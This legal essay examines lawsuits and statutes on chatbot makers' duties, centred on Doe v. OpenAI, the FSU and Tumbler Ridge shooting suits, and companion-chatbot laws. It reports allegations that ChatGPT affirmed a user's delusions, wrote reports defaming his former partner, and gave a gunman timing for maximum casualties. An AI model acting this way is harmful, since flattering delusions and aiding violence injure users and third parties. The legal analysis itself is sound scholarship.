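In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco on 9 April, a woman is suing over what OpenAI knew about her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who used GPT-4o heavily. She alleges that over months it convinced him that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". She also alleges that ChatGPT wrote dozens of clinical-looking reports portraying her as abusive, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues.

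Doe names persistent memory as part of the defective design. She lists it, with recall across sessions and a more humanlike style, among features "designed to deepen emotional engagement". She argues that these features let the system mirror a user's beliefs over time and seem uniquely understanding.

The research supports only part of this. The two large trials that varied memory found that it did little by itself to make people feel attached. But Bensal and colleagues found that stored notes made models much more likely to repeat a user's mistaken view, which is closer to what Doe describes. Her case would therefore be stronger if she argued that memory preserved the man's delusions rather than that it made him attached to the chatbot. To prove either, she would need to know what ChatGPT had stored about him and when it used that information.

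The rest of her case concerns OpenAI's decisions. On 28 August 2025, the company told the man it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld the ban the same day. The next day it said the ban had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. In January 2026 the police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial.

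These are allegations, and some are better supported than others. Doe had not seen the man's chats when she sued. She relied on reports he had sent her, his own descriptions, a screenshot, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her. The complaint quotes the emails about the ban at length, so those would be easy to check. Her evidence of what the chatbot told him is much less direct. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

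If her account is right, the company's knowledge came from an automated detector, a staff member who reviewed the man's ChatGPT account, and an email from the victim, so it would have known the same things even if he had switched off ChatGPT's memory.

Doe also tries to avoid the rule that there is generally no duty to rescue. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk. In her request for an emergency order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she argues that OpenAI put her "in a position of peril" and so can't disclaim a duty to her. Restoring a banned account was an act, and courts hold people liable for acts more readily than for failures to act. On this argument, she doesn't have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with anyone.

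### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI denies that it has a general duty to warn. In May 2026 the widow of a man killed in the 2025 Florida State University shooting sued the company. State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about the time and place that would produce the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

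The strength of the argument about knowledge depends on why the company didn't know. If the man's plan showed only when someone read many conversations together, it matters whether OpenAI could reasonably have read them that way. Lange's duty to know would require OpenAI to do so, but that duty is moral rather than legal. A court might well accept that a company can't read everything, particularly if few of the man's questions looked alarming by themselves.

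OpenAI can't as easily claim ignorance about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where the killer had also used ChatGPT. She killed eight people and injured dozens in February 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI staff had flagged her conversations as dangerous and that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). By September, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In December, it argued that it doesn't have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

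This is a fair reading of *Tarasoff*, at least as California has narrowed it. The company has an enormous number of customers and no clinical role, unlike a psychotherapist, who has training, a licence and a patient she has agreed to treat. But if the province is right, the people who flagged the conversations had already made the sort of judgment that *Tarasoff* expects of a therapist. The company would then be arguing that it may keep quiet about a serious danger it knows about. The law may allow this, but most people would think much less of the drinker at the bar if he made the same defence.

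OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the killer's requests over 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company made a similar argument in 2025 about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

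OpenAI can use these figures to argue that the model kept responding properly and the user ignored it. The families can answer that the software flagged a problem each of the 500 times it made a recommendation. A school nurse who kept telling the same pupil to see a doctor would surely have called his parents long before the hundredth time. The figures don't show how serious each occasion was, and models sometimes offer help to people who don't need it. Still, if the last recommendation was much like the first, the system was treating each warning sign as new. OpenAI's safety summaries, which it described in May 2026, are meant to fix this.

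### What judges have decided

Judges have mostly ruled on which claims may go forward. The earliest important ruling came in May 2025 in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after using Character.AI. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reported that Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, treated the chatbot as a product, and rejected at that stage the company's argument that its output was protected speech. She also refused to dismiss the company's two founders from the case, according to Tech Justice Law, a legal group that supports such suits. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true.

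In Doe's case, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs. Her application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), went further than this order and also asked the court to make the company notify the police if it had any reason to think the man threatened particular people or the public. An emergency order keeps matters as they are until the court can hear them properly, so this one doesn't show that OpenAI owed Doe a warning.

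In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while similar cases went ahead in the California courts. He observed that a claim for failing to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. If other courts take the same approach, a user's history will be important evidence because it can show what the company knew, whether or not it also creates a relationship with separate duties.

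By December 2026, 33 suits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that a central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas a customer injured by a service normally has to prove negligence. OpenAI says it provides a service. Courts have usually treated software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), though Judge Conway did not.

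Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also affects how much an ongoing relationship matters. If it is a product, memory is a part that the developer may have designed badly, like a faulty brake, and a customer can complain about it on her first day without showing that months of use created an obligation. If it is a service, the families have to establish a duty of care, and the arguments about dependence and control become much more important.

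*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their accusations resemble claims Meta had recently settled.

### The companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, known as SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Both require some response to users who may be suicidal, but they differ in which products they cover and who can enforce them.

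| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters | Systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions |
| Danger to the user | The operator needs a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services | The operator needs a protocol for preventing harmful content about suicide and referring users who express suicidal thoughts, and must publish it |
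| Reminders that the companion is not human | To all users at the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours of continuing use | Where a reasonable person might be misled; users known to be minors also get a reminder to take a break every three hours |
| Enforcement | The state's attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation can sue |

Memory therefore helps determine whether New York's law applies. A system that retains nothing from earlier conversations doesn't meet the definition, however warmly it talks, so the law requires less of it. California's wording is broader, but a relationship across multiple interactions is difficult to sustain without some memory. California's law also exempts some voice-activated speakers, provided, among other conditions, that they don't sustain such a relationship.

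Once a product is covered, its history with a particular user makes almost no difference. The operator owes the same referral to someone who mentions suicide on her first evening as to someone who mentions it after two years of using the companion. The only duty to the user that depends on length of use applies after three hours of continuing conversation. Neither law requires a company to compare this month's conversations with last month's, and the woman in the ten-week example has said nothing that would require a referral.

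Coverage also depends on the type of product. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. New York excludes systems that a company primarily designs and markets for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Whether New York's law covers a general assistant that some users also confide in may depend on how the company advertises it.

Under New York's definition, one of the things that makes a system a companion is asking about feelings without being prompted, which people expect Joan to do. A developer could therefore stay outside the law by building an assistant that remembers everything but never asks how anyone is. Few developers would go to that trouble, because the law requires little. But if lawmakers attach heavier duties to the same definition, they will give developers a reason to build less attentive assistants.

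California's law is more useful to injured users because they can enforce it themselves and recover at least $1,000 for each violation. It also leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that follows its protocol perfectly can still face a negligence claim.

### Wu's argument about European law

Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that European law was built for harms other than those AI companions can cause. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), Wu considers the AI Act, the Medical Devices Regulation, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), the Digital Services Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Together these laws protect people's rights and regulate products, but Wu thinks neither approach suits a companion that people use for emotional support over a long period.

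One mismatch is between rights and harm that arises within a relationship. The woman might agree to everything her companion stores about her, and the company might handle her data properly, while she gradually stops seeing her friends. Wu also contrasts static vulnerability with vulnerability that emerges over time. The AI Act, for example, bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The woman may have had none of these weaknesses in week one and may still depend heavily on the companion by week ten. The third mismatch is between rules for products and the need for continuous oversight of care. A regulator can inspect a companion before it goes on sale and find nothing wrong, because the trouble develops only through use.

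The last of these criticisms is now weaker. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for defects caused by later updates, or by its failure to supply a safety update, while it still controls the software. Europe has legislated on the issue that the San Francisco families are still fighting over. The directive also covers damage to psychological health, but only if it is medically recognised. Someone who has lost touch with her friends but is not ill would have no claim, which supports Wu's point about relational harm.

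Wu proposes a "relational duty of care" that would arise from a user's serious need. It would fall mainly on the company that operates the application, and partly on others in the supply chain. Courts and regulators would use it to interpret existing safety standards and the state's obligations to protect fundamental rights, so it would not be a new statute. It would also differ from a doctor's duty to a patient, since only one of the four types of companion that Wu distinguishes is a medical device.

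This duty is closer to Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable than to Richardson's partial entrustment, because it begins with need rather than permission. Even a system without memory could have it if the need was plain within one conversation. However, "serious need" is harder to identify in a decline than in a crisis. If the duty begins only once the need is obvious, it will begin late in cases of the emergent vulnerability that Wu wants the law to recognise.

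### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents on how their models should behave. Both address reliance more directly than the statutes do.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 directs the model to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wants. Reliance is acceptable under the constitution if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for code and does not want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other support too. OpenAI added a section on users' real-world ties to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in late 2025. The Model Spec directs ChatGPT to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself, even with people who regard it as a companion.

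These rules apply from the first message, so a long-standing user has no stronger claim under them than a new one. But her history affects whether the model can follow them. One request for comfort isn't evidence of dependence, but a request every night for two months might be. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude, unlike a human professional, often can't remember earlier conversations. Now that Claude has memory by default, that limitation is a weaker excuse for missing such a pattern, although the memory excludes health topics by default, which removes some of the evidence Claude would need.

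Developers can also easily change these documents. Doe alleges that OpenAI's 2022 guidelines instructed the model to reject false premises, and that OpenAI later removed this instruction and added one to stay in difficult conversations. Whether or not her account is fair, OpenAI did not need users' agreement to change its guidelines. Outsiders can still judge a company against its published rules. Doe cites OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited harassment and the profiling of individuals, to argue that the company let the man break its rules. American courts generally treat a company's policies as evidence of what reasonable care would have been, without treating every breach as negligence.

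### When a company contacts someone else

OpenAI described its practice in *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, about three weeks after Doe sued. Automated systems look for signs of danger, including patterns that emerge only across several conversations. Trained staff review what the systems flag and can escalate the most serious cases for investigation. If conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. It does not require the user to have named a target, a method and a time, because it regards its criteria as flexible.

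Human review should catch many of the false alarms, but reviewers also make mistakes. According to Doe, the detector correctly flagged her former boyfriend, and the human reviewer restored his access.

When users may harm themselves, OpenAI mostly urges them to seek help themselves. ChatGPT provides crisis numbers, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, sharing only the information needed to keep the teenager safe. OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact it could notify when they might need more support.

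A trusted contact is the best of these arrangements for a slow decline. The woman could choose her sister, who knows her and can ring for a chat, which is a better response than a police visit when she has stopped cooking dinner. She would also have agreed to it beforehand, which removes much of the objection to monitoring. How much it would help depends on what triggers a notification. If the threshold is close to suicide, her sister will hear nothing about the ten weeks of decline. If it is much lower, her sister may get messages about every bad mood, and the woman may start hiding her moods from the assistant.

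### Whether users can rely on these statements

Some of what developers publish is too general to be legally binding. A rule that a model should care about long-term wellbeing describes what the company is trying to train, and both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes fall short. Few users read these documents, and it would be hard for anyone to show that relying on one had harmed them.

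"We notify law enforcement" is much more definite. It describes something the company's staff do, under stated conditions, to protect people from violence. Reliance is again the difficulty, because a person planning an attack doesn't rely on OpenAI to report him, and his victims have usually never thought about what he types into ChatGPT. The victims would probably have to show that the company's failure to report him increased their danger, and usually it leaves the danger unchanged.

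Doe might have a better argument, because OpenAI wrote to her. She had described a specific man and a specific danger, and the company answered that it was carefully reviewing the information. Someone in her position who put off going to the police because of that answer would have relied on it as the sailors relied on the lighthouse. If she had gone to the police anyway, the reply would still have been poor, but it would have contributed less to her injury.

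The strongest case would involve a feature a user turns on for her own protection. Suppose the woman names her sister as a trusted contact, and the sister, who used to ring every evening, now assumes she will hear if anything is wrong. If the system then fails because the company was careless, both women have given up something because they relied on it. Their position would be much like that of the visually impaired man who relied on his assistant to get around the city. How long the woman has used the assistant matters only a little.

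A companion's own promises are harder to classify. If it tells a user every night that it will notice when she isn't well, she has more reason to believe that than a policy page she has never opened. A company will answer that the software generated the sentence and that its terms of service disclaim any such promise. Consumer law may help her more than tort law, since liability for deceptive practices generally depends on the impression a business gives its customers. Doe has brought a claim under California's unfair competition law as well as claims for negligence.

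If developers could be sued over every safety measure they describe, they would describe fewer of them, and users would know less about what protects them. The lighthouse rule suggests a reasonable limit. A developer needn't promise to watch over anyone, and it can stop doing so, but it should tell the people relying on it before it stops.
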